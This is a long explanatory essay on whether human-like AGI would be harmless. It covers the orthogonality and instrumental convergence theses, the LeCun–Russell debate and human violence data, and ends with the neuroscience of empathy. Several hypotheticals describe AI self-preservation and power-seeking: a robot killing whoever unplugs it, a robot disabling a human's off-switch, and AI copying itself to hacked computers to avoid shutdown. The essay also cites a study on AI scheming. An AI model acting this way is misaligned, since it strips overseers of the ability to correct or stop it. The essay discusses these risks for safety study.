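# Why human-like general intelligence is not reliably harmless, and which human restraints could be built into machines

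## The claim that a human-like machine would be harmless

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that can learn and plan across most domains, as people do, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Researchers disagree about whether such a machine would endanger people. One argument that it would not is that nearly all adults have general intelligence, and most of them never kill, rob or enslave anybody. On this view, a machine with similar intelligence would be similarly harmless.

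In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are general intelligences.
2. Most people rarely harm others.
3. Therefore a machine with human-like general intelligence would rarely harm others.

*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, a 2025 essay by a researcher who has also written about the safety of brain-inspired AI, calls this kind of inference "probably wrong and quite dangerous".

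Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, would object to step 1. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he denies that human intelligence is general at all. He says evolution fitted it to survival, which is why a thirty-dollar gadget can beat a person at chess. But he also has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. He objects to the word "general", and the argument works without that word as long as the machine's abilities range about as widely as a person's.

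Step 2 has terrible exceptions in war and genocide, but even if it is true as a rule, step 3 does not follow. People are general intelligences and nearly all of them sleep at night, yet nobody infers that a generally intelligent machine would sleep. Step 3 follows only with the added premise that whatever keeps people from harming each other comes with their intelligence. It may instead come from motives such as compassion, or from circumstances such as living among neighbours who are about as strong as oneself and can call the police.

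### Behaviour, learning and motives

The claim that a human-like machine would be harmless sounds stronger than it is because "human-like" can refer to how a machine behaves, how it learns or what it wants.

A machine resembles people in behaviour if it acts as they would in the situations where somebody has compared them, but it may do so for different reasons. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi, in a setting where promoting human welfare happens to be the best way to get more digits. While that remains true, the machine promotes human welfare, and anyone comparing its behaviour with a kind person's would find no significant difference. Its conduct changes as soon as it expects to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

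Sharing the brain's learning algorithm is a deeper likeness, but it would not make a machine reliably harmless. Some researchers expect "brain-like AGI", a machine that learns the way the human brain does. A learning procedure turns experience into knowledge and skill, but what the learner comes to want also depends on its reward function, the rule that scores what happens to it. Psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by little remorse and little concern for what others feel, is some evidence that ability and motives can vary separately in people, because it leaves reasoning largely intact. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* puts the share of psychopaths and sociopaths at 5 to 10 per cent of the population and holds that the innate mechanisms behind good conduct are weak or absent in them, as in every AI system so far. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives 4 per cent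 for sociopaths in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). These figures are rough and the groups are loosely defined, but even a small number of such people would show that a human brain can learn and plan well without the usual restraint.

So the argument requires a machine with something like human motives, because only such a machine would have whatever makes another's suffering unwelcome to a person. Even that may not be enough. In a comment below the 2025 essay, its author adds that people are not well-behaved outside their particular social setting, and that an AGI would not share that setting. This leaves a narrower conclusion than step 3, that a machine with human motives, in circumstances like those in which people live, would rarely harm others. That is plausible, but engineers would have to build such a machine, and the conclusion gives no assurance about what they will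 get if they aim at intelligence alone.

### Intelligence without human goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and this skill doesn't determine what the ends are. A brilliant machine could care only about the number of grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

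A machine intelligent enough to discover that harming people is wrong might still harm them. If David Hume was right that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire, the machine could know that harm is wrong and have no desire to avoid it. Bostrom argues that the machine might still do harm even if Hume was wrong. A strong enough desire could outweigh the moral belief. And if fully grasping moral truth does motivate everyone who grasps it, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty to grasp it. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability makes an agent powerful.

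The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a forecast. Bostrom separately added in 2012 that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human ones. That claim has since become harder to assess, because language models pick up a good deal of human behaviour from human text.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is a reason to doubt that most possible goals would leave people alone, including harmless-sounding ones such as counting sand. Certain intermediate aims improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals from being changed, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

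Omohundro, on whose earlier work Bostrom draws, explains the idea with a robot that values only winning games of chess. If somebody unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent the unplugging, if necessary by killing the person who keeps trying. Money and computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to rob banks and break into computers. Nothing in its goal counts against murder or theft. Omohundro writes that the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". This reasoning does not depend on how the robot learns. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applies it to neural networks, theorem provers and any other design, so it would also apply to a machine with a brain-like learning algorithm.

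Omohundro and Bostrom both attach conditions to their claims. The tendencies Omohundro describes operate unless something in the system counteracts them, and *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) exempts odd goals such as turning oneself off. Bostrom notes that an agent with no easy way to gather resources may not find the effort worthwhile, and that the reasoning becomes complicated when an agent has rivals of similar power. These exceptions fit ordinary human life fairly well. People also have a use for money and safety, but most care about somebody else, none can do much alone, and all live among others of similar power.

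### Whether a machine needs a drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador think the fear that a clever machine would seize power is misplaced. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, they argue that people expect this because intelligence was key to social dominance in our own violent primate line. AI systems were not shaped by natural selection, which gave animals a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Even among intelligent animals, female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans do not seek dominance, while the males of both species fight over mates. Dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker also argues, in *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract in Popular Science from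 his book *Enlightenment Now*, that people who expect intelligence to lead to conquest are confusing thinking with wanting. He says engineers could just as easily design a mind like those of the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that willingly cook themselves for people to eat.

Much of LeCun and Zador's argument restates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since they hold that intelligence supplies the means but does not determine the goal. The same point applies to kindness, though they do not draw this out. Pity, guilt and the care of children are also, as far as anyone knows, products of evolution. If a machine has no wish to rule because natural selection never shaped it, then it also has no wish to avoid hurting people, for the same reason. Their position therefore undermines the argument from human harmlessness, which needs the premise that the machine would share human restraints.

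LeCun's later proposals fit this reading. In August 2025 Fortune reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to start seeking power and wanted companies to give their models "maternal instincts". LeCun answered that he had long proposed something similar. According to TechSpot, he wants engineers to hardwire guardrails into AI systems, above all empathy and submission to humans, which would work like instincts in animals. Hinton and LeCun both assume that someone has to build restraint into the machine.

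The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied directly to LeCun and Zador in a 2019 public exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, which is worth 1. A person nearby has a probability *p* of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever *p* is above zero, and the calculation doesn't depend on hatred, ambition or fear of death. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for the same reason. He compares this to filing tax returns, which people do to save themselves trouble and not because anyone thinks they have a drive to file.

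The same calculation shows why LeCun's answer is partly right. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty *h* from the reward whenever the robot harms someone. Pressing the button now brings 1 − *h*, so the robot leaves it alone as long as *h* is greater than *p*. LeCun said that such terms are easy to add and that leaving them out would be like building cars without brakes. He was also ready to correct the objective whenever bad effects turned up. Zador objected to the example itself, arguing that killing people invites retaliation and is seldom the best plan for a robot that is not all-powerful. That is true of a weak robot, but it makes the robot's good conduct depend on its weakness.

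The participants still disagreed about whether people will add the right terms to a machine's objective in time. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to add one by one. LeCun's own list gives Mallah some support, since one of the rules The Decoder quotes from LeCun's 2025 post is against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks once the side effects became clear. Russell used the same example against him, because a company with billions of users had still begun with the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, but that Russell would not, because human survival was at stake.

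LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrives. This is true of a machine that stops when the job is done, but not necessarily of one that maximises the probability of having done it. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps gathering resources to recount them, because each recount makes it slightly more certain and it has no other goal to pursue.

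Pinker has a different answer to the worry about badly chosen goals. He argues that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to understand what people meant, because intelligence includes weighing conflicting aims and reading intentions. But his own distinction between thinking and wanting undermines this argument, since a machine could know what people meant without wanting to do it. The AI researcher Victoria Krakovna makes a similar point in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), where she notes that people understand what their appetites evolved for and eat sugar anyway.

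Neither side has had much decisive evidence. LeCun took the lack of domination among orangutans as a sign that instrumental goals are weak compared with hardwired ones, but an orangutan has no easy way to turn extra power into anything it wants, so Bostrom would not expect it to seek power. Pinker observed in 2018 that no program had tried to take over the laboratory, and LeCun said a year later that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Both remarks predate the agents that companies now build from language models, and by 2025 Fortune could cite a study that found AI capable of "scheming", or pursuing goals in conflict with those of humans. Such findings favour Russell to the extent that nobody trained the AI to behave that way. LeCun could fairly count it as evidence for his side if a capable agent had an open-ended task and an easy way to block its own shutdown, but did not block it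 once its designers had added a simple safeguard. Alex Turner, who reviewed the debate on his site TurnTrout, thought the participants should have argued about how likely it is, given what one believes about a machine's objective, that seeking power is its best course or that training will make it seek power.

### Three tests for a restraint

If someone has to build restraint into a machine, humans are the natural model. A restraint here means anything that makes an agent less likely to harm others when harming them would serve its other goals. People have several restraints, and whether any of them would be useful in a machine depends on three things.

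One question is whether researchers understand how restraints such as pity work. To build pity into a machine, they would need to know what triggers it, how it affects a person's choices and what shuts it down. The 2025 essay describes prosocial instincts, which move people to benefit others, as "tricky to reverse-engineer".

Engineers must also be able to implement the mechanism. Krakovna's point about sugar is a practical difficulty here, because a machine can have an accurate description of human sympathy that doesn't affect its goals. The mechanism has to influence those goals. Some human restraints may also depend on things a machine might not have, such as a body that can be hurt.

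Finally, the restraint would have to hold in a machine that is faster and stronger than the people around it and can copy itself. Omohundro notes that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, and he wants a similar structure for machines. But human laws are enforced against offenders who are weaker than the state. Krakovna expects that a general AI with internet access could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, and might then be impossible to shut down. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* adds that many fast copies of a single human-level mind would share the same values, and so might coordinate far better than any human group.

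One commenter there replies that this speed is not guaranteed, since a machine with human intelligence might run fifty times slower than a person for its first few decades. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to copying. A machine's speed depends on its hardware, and its strength depends largely on what people connect it to. Copying requires only that the mind is a program and that somebody, or the program itself, has access to a second computer.

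## How harmless people are

Step 2 of the argument from human harmlessness, that most people rarely harm others, is easiest to test with homicide data. The authorities learn of killings more reliably than of other crimes, so UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026), the guide to the homicide data of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, treats the homicide count as a proxy for violent crime in general. UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) gives a world rate of 5.1 victims per 100,000 people in 2024, down from 5.9 in 2015. If every victim had a different killer, about one person in 20,000 killed somebody in 2024. At that rate, there would be roughly one homicide for every 280 people over seventy years.

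How often people kill depends heavily on their circumstances. Homicide rates differ several hundredfold between countries. *List of countries by intentional homicide rate*, which collects UNODC's national figures, lists 0.07 homicides per 100,000 people for Singapore, 0.23 for Japan, 5.8 for the United States, 43.7 for South Africa and 49.4 for Jamaica, all for 2022 or 2023. Rates can also change fast within a country. Infobae's *Honduras encabezó la violencia en Centroamérica en 2025* (2026), which reports the yearly count by the research group InSight Crime, gives 6,656 murders in El Salvador in 2015 and 82 in 2025. Salvadorans' nature can't have changed in ten years. Their government broke up the main gangs under emergency powers from 2022, though the number of murders had already fallen a long way by then. In Ecuador, the capture of a gang leader set off a fight over his territory, and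 Confirmado's *Homicidios bajan en América Latina, pero Ecuador alcanza su nivel más violento* reports a record national rate of 50.9 in 2025.

The world homicide rate is partly an estimate. If a country has reported only one year since 2000, UNODC uses that year's rate for all the others. The rate also depends on definitions, since UNODC counts dowry deaths in India as intentional homicide but Indian law does not. It excludes beatings, rape and fraud, which are all far more common than murder, so the claim that people "rarely harm" others is better supported for killing than for harm in general. Close ties do not guarantee safety either. According to the UN Statistics Division, partners or relatives committed almost 60 per cent of the intentional killings of women and girls in 2024, and 11 per cent of those of men and boys.

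### War and mass killing

Homicide figures cover unlawful killing, so they leave out most deaths in war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counted about 244,600 deaths in organised violence in 2025, or about 3 per 100,000 people. Homicide therefore probably killed more people than war did, even though *UCDP* (2026) ranks 2025 as the second bloodiest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of the deaths. Another 76,500 people died in what UCDP calls one-sided violence, in which a government or an armed group deliberately kills civilians, much of it around the Sudanese city of El Fasher.

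These totals are less certain than they look. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, an overview for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, uses UCDP's data but gives a different total, more than 255,000 deaths. The figures for civilians differ more. UCDP's count of one-sided killings rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025, while the UN human rights office recorded a 23 per cent fall in civilian deaths, to 37,163. The office counts the deaths it can document, whether or not anyone intended them, and it could not tell whether a further 13,165 victims were civilians. Its total for 2024 was also unusually high, partly because Syrian records of earlier deaths became accessible that year, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions*, so the fall doesn't show that armed groups had become more merciful.

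Neither count includes people who die of hunger or disease because of a war, and such deaths can outnumber the direct ones. The International Rescue Committee estimated in 2008 that war and its aftermath had caused 5.4 million deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo since 1998. The Human Security Report Project objected that the committee had assumed too low a peacetime death rate, which would make the war look deadlier than it was.

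Estimates of mass killing by states in the twentieth century vary even more. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino, in *Final Solutions* (2004), puts the number of victims at between 60 and 150 million. R. J. Rummel gave 169 million murders by governments in *Death by Government* (1994) and later raised the figure to 262 million, mainly by adding deaths under colonial rule and in China's famine of 1958 to 1962, which he had come to regard as murder. Critics complain that he combined secondary estimates of very uneven quality. The dispute over famine is partly about intent, because a government may starve people on purpose, or may keep taking their grain without caring whether they live. Even the lowest of these figures is far too high to treat mass killing as a minor exception to human harmlessness.

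Rare disasters can do more harm than all the ordinary years between them. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argue that a few enormous wars account for most war deaths in history. If that is right, several decades without a world war are weak evidence that people have become more peaceful, and the average death toll over those decades will probably underestimate the long-run average.

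### How peaceful people come to kill in groups

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham offers an explanation for why people are mild in daily life yet wage large wars. He separates reactive aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from proactive aggression, which is planned. People rarely attack members of their own community in anger, and chimpanzees do so at least a hundred times as often. But people are very good at planned attacks, especially when a group can overwhelm its victim at little risk. If he is right, daily mildness and large-scale war have partly separate psychological roots, so we can infer little about war from how peacefully people usually behave.

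Some of the motives that make people kind to each other also help them fight. A soldier may go into battle out of loyalty to his friends and fear of their contempt. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), simulated populations in which individuals could be generous or selfish towards their own group, and tolerant or hostile towards others. Generosity and hostility tended to spread together, because groups with many members who had both traits won their conflicts. The simulation shows that kindness within a group need not lead to kindness outside it, though it can't establish what happened in prehistory.

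Organisation also lets a small number of killers kill a great many people. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 mostly middle-aged men. Before the battalion's first massacre, at the Polish village of Józefów in 1942, its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward. The battalion shot some 1,500 Jews that day, and eventually shot at least 38,000 and put another 45,000 on trains to the Treblinka death camp. Browning thinks conformity explains more of this than fanaticism, since a man who refused left the shooting to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records, blamed a murderous antisemitism that he believed most Germans shared. On either account, men with no record of violence killed on a huge scale once their society had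 put the victims outside its protection.

### Obedience

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, began testing in 1961 how far people would go in hurting a stranger when an authority told them to. In the best-known condition, he recruited forty men for what they believed was a study of memory. Each man, as the "teacher", gave a "learner" in the next room an electric shock after every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter urged him on with up to four set phrases. All forty men went to at least 300 volts, and 26 went to 450.

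The figure of 65 per cent depended strongly on how the experiment was set up, though people often treat it as a fact about human nature. In other versions, the share who went to the maximum fell to 40 per cent when the learner sat in the same room, and to 30 per cent when the teacher had to press the learner's hand onto a plate. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth obeyed to the end. When two other "teachers", also accomplices, refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. When somebody else operated the switch and the participant had a subsidiary task, 37 of 40 did. Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 of the conditions in *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and found that 43.6 per cent of 740 participants had gone to the maximum.

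Some of Milgram's participants may not have believed the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues, in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020), reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant and found that participants who thought the learner was really in pain were more likely to stop. This considerably weakens the usual reading of the experiments, although those who defied the experimenter also had a motive to claim afterwards that they had believed in the pain. A field experiment avoids this problem. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling had an unknown "doctor" telephone hospital nurses and order an excessive dose of an unfamiliar drug, and 21 of 22 were ready to give it before an observer stopped them. But when Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and nurses who could consult their colleagues, 16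 of 18 did not comply.

Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment, so Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), he reports that 28 of 40 participants were ready to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's equivalent condition. Most of Milgram's participants who continued past 150 volts went on to the highest voltage, so Burger thought his result was a fair guide to what a full version would find. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017), found that 72 of 80 Polish participants pressed the last of ten buttons. Both results show that people will still begin giving shocks, but neither study tested whether as many would complete Milgram's full procedure.

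Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that the participants were obeying orders. They think the participants identified with the scientist and believed that the work was worthwhile. In Burger's version, nobody continued after being told that they had no other choice, the only prompt that was plainly an order. If Haslam and Reicher are right, people in such settings do harm because they think they are helping, so ordinary good will does not stop them from serving a bad cause.

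### Power

Milgram's participants could tell themselves that somebody else was responsible. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues studied what people do when the decision is their own. Participants played games for real money in which a leader decided how much the leader and the followers would earn. Leaders could benefit the whole group, or take an antisocial option that raised their own earnings but shrank the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders were more corrupt when they had more followers and when they had more options, and each had an independent effect.

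The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over repeated decisions. Corruption was highest among leaders who had a lot of power and whose testosterone was high at the start. Leaders who scored as more honest made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on.

Other psychologists think power mainly brings out traits people already have. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), measured participants' moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person was to their view of themselves. They then asked some participants to write about a time they had held power and others to write about an ordinary day. Afterwards everyone could take between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool that would run out if people took too much. Those who had written about an ordinary day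 took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5. Similarly, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh found in 2001 that reminders of power made people who habitually attend to others' needs behave more responsibly and made more calculating people more selfish.

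Both lines of research found that character matters, but they differ on whether good character lasts. Bendahan and colleagues have the better evidence on this because the leaders in their study repeatedly controlled other people's money, while participants in the other research wrote essays about power without being given any.

The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned 24 students to be guards or prisoners and ended the experiment after six days because some guards had become cruel. Thibault Le Texier went through the archives for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) and found that the experimenters had told the guards how they wanted the prisoners treated. The guards may therefore have been cruel as much because of these instructions as because of their power over the prisoners.

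Laboratory experiments may understate or overstate the harm people do with real power. The sums are small and the leader's role lasts only hours, so leaders have little to gain and little time to get used to command. Experimenters also assign power at random, while in politics and business people compete for it, and the winners may be more ruthless than average to begin with. On the other hand, a laboratory leader is usually anonymous and answers to nobody, whereas most officials have superiors, rivals and a reputation to lose.

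Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats in New York ignore parking fines, which created something close to a natural experiment. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel, in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), found that diplomats from the least corrupt countries, such as Norway, left almost no fines unpaid, while Kuwait's mission averaged about 250 per diplomat over five years. So some people behaved well with no threat of punishment. But when the city gained the right to take away diplomats' number plates, unpaid violations fell by almost 98 per cent, which suggests that character had done very little to restrain some of them. Bribery among public officials is also uneven. According to the UN Statistics Division, 9 per cent of people in high-income countries who had dealt with an official in the past year had paid a bribe or been asked for one, compared with 27 per cent in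 low-income countries.

### Whether intelligence makes people cooperate

If intelligence makes people more cooperative, it might supply some of the restraint that the argument from human harmlessness needs. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested whether it does in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave participants a reasoning test, divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. In each round, both players earned 48 points if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12.

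After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. Two players who always cooperated could expect 4 × 48 = 192 points each. A player who defected from the start, against a partner who responded by defecting from then on, could expect 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With experience, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones.

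Proto and colleagues attribute this to foresight and consistency rather than greater kindness. In their explanation, intelligent players see the long-run loss that follows a short-run gain and stick more consistently to a strategy, while less intelligent players more often break off cooperation that is working. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, the difference between the groups disappeared. Cooperation was then worth much less, since the same calculation gives 96 points against 75. Agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness, raised cooperation only for a while.

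The result therefore depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. Suppose one player is so strong that the other always has to cooperate. With the same payoffs, the stronger player can expect 4 × 50 = 200 points by defecting every time and 192 by cooperating. The reasoning that led intelligent players to cooperate with their equals now leads them to exploit the weaker player, and more intelligence only makes this easier to see. Education has not prevented people from planning atrocities either. About half of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates.

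### How people treat animals

Animals are the clearest case of weaker beings who cannot retaliate, bargain or vote. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke's *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually from 2000 to 2019* (2024) puts the yearly catch of wild fish at between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion. Farmers keep many of the land animals in conditions that would be criminal cruelty if the animals were pets, and they kill most meat chickens at about six weeks old. Hardly anyone involved hates chickens, but people want cheap meat, and any concern they feel for the birds is too weak to change what they buy.

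Self-interest also seems to affect who receives concern. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status and mind to meat animals* (2010), Loughnan, Haslam and Brock Bastian gave people either dried beef or nuts and then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten beef thought fewer animals deserved moral concern and rated the moral status of cows lower. The experiment was small and relied on a questionnaire, but the result fits the long history of slave-owners who convinced themselves that slaves felt less than they did.

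People have also extended their concern to animals without being threatened into it. Most countries have laws against cruelty, some people give up meat, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. These changes show that a stronger species can restrain itself for the sake of a weaker one, but they have been slow and partial, and they have gone furthest where people had to give up the least.

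The analogy with machines is limited because people, unlike hens, can explain what hurts them and would help design the machine. But a machine with human motives might also learn from people to ignore the suffering of certain groups. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Matti Wilks and colleagues asked adults and children aged five to nine whom to save in imaginary emergencies. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one person. Almost all the adults would save one person rather than a hundred dogs or a hundred pigs.

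## How the brain holds people back from harming others

Most people find it unpleasant to hurt somebody, even a stranger who could never find out who did it. Psychologists call this harm aversion, and much of it seems to depend on empathy, which can be cognitive or affective. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. It doesn't protect anyone by itself, since con men need it to deceive people. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels, which gives people a reason to stop hurting someone because the victim's distress upsets them too.

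Neuroscientists have a rough account of how the brain holds people back from harming others. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, responds to signs of fear or pain in someone else and helps the brain learn to avoid whatever caused them. The anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which help make a person's own pain unpleasant, also become active when someone else is in pain. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), just above the eyes, helps weigh this discomfort against whatever the person stands to gain by causing harm. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others, and the brain probably doesn't perform them in strict order.

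### From a frightened face to stopping

In *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair proposed the violence inhibition model, which drew on the study of animal fights. A dog that is losing often rolls over and exposes its throat, and the winner usually stops biting. Blair suggested that people have a similar mechanism, which makes an attacker draw back at the sight of a sad or frightened face or the sound of crying. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, a review of research on persistently antisocial young people, mentions an experiment in which a sad face stopped children's aggression.

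A reflex that interrupts a fight would not prevent a poisoning, so Blair proposed that people learn to avoid other kinds of harm. When a child hits a playmate, the playmate's tears trigger the reflex. After enough repetitions, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant, much as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. If this is right, adults should recoil from violent acts even when nobody suffers. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found something like this in *Simulating Murder* (2012). They asked participants to hit an experimenter's false leg with a hammer or fire a disabled gun at his face. The participants knew these acts were harmless, but their blood vessels constricted (a sign of stress) more than when they watched somebody else perform them.

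Work by Patricia Lockwood and colleagues, reported in Neuroscience News' *Automatic Decision-Making Prevents Us Harming Others*, also suggests that harm aversion is partly habit. Participants learned to avoid electric shocks to themselves and to a stranger. When the stranger was at risk, they relied more on "model-free" learning, which stores a value for an action without working out its consequences each time.

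Blair expected the mechanism to be weak in people with psychopathy. In 1997 he and his colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 other prisoners and measured how much they sweated. The psychopathic men responded less to pictures of people in distress, but about as much as the others to threatening pictures. Blair had also predicted that psychopathic offenders would fail to separate moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as dress codes, and reported in 1995 that they did. But when Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave 109 prisoners a stricter version of his test in 2012, those with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the rest. They seem to know which acts are wrong, so whatever they lack is probably not moral knowledge.

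The original model also had a gap. People with psychopathy tend to learn poorly from punishments that befall themselves, and a mechanism that reacts only to other people's distress cannot explain that. Blair's later theory, the integrated emotion systems model, is broader. As *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* summarises it, the amygdala links actions to rewards and punishments of all kinds. Another person's fear or sadness works as a punishment, and their happiness as a reward. A child whose amygdala does this badly never comes to associate hurting people with anything unpleasant, so aggression remains one more way of getting things. Later versions give a larger role to the vmPFC and the striatum, which use these learned values when a person chooses what to do. (The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed a reward of a similar kind for machines.)

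Other researchers think the amygdala mainly helps by directing attention to the eyes, where fear is easiest to see. This view is supported by the finding that patients with amygdala damage and children with psychopathic traits recognise fear better when told to look at the eyes. Abigail Marsh objects in *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (2013) that psychopathy also impairs the recognition of fear in voices and written statements, where looking at the eyes can't help. She concludes that the amygdala helps people represent fear internally, and that those who can't do this have trouble recognising it in others.

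A woman known as S.M. is harder for any theory centred on the amygdala to explain. Disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain, and she has great difficulty recognising fear in faces, but she is friendly and not at all callous. The damage may have come late enough in childhood that she had already learned that hurting people is bad, or the amygdala may matter less than Blair supposed.

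### Sharing another person's pain

Tania Singer and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on shared pain, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). They scanned 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. Electrodes gave a painful shock either to her hand or to his, and a signal on a screen showed her who would receive it. The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate became active in both cases. The areas that register where a pain is and what it feels like responded only to her own pain. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires had stronger responses to their partner's pain.

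The division is less sharp than the title suggests. In *What Are You Feeling?*, participants who concentrated on the intensity of another person's pain showed more activity in sensory areas. It is also unclear whether activity in the same place means the same feeling, because one point in a brain scan covers an enormous number of neurons. *Different circuits for different pain* (Zaki, Ochsner and colleagues, 2007) found that the shared regions communicate with different networks depending on who is in pain. However, *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes recordings from single neurons in the human cingulate that responded both to a painful stimulus and to the sight of someone else receiving it.

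Experiments that alter the system are more informative than scans of it. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people a fake painkiller, which reduced both their own pain and the empathy they reported for someone else's. A drug that blocks the body's natural opioids removed both effects, so the two kinds of pain probably share some chemistry as well as a location. Julen Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues tested rats in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020). Each rat had two levers that delivered food, and the researchers arranged for the one it preferred to shock a neighbouring rat as well. Many rats began to use that lever less, but this reluctance shrank when the researchers temporarily shut down the anterior cingulate. It also had a limit, as rats would give up a lever that delivered twice as much food as the other, but not one that delivered three times as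 much.

*Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* notes that people born unable to feel pain are still distressed by images of injury. Their distress may come from thinking about what the injury means to the victim. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to build artificial empathy into a machine without a body, although these people do have bodies and know other kinds of suffering.

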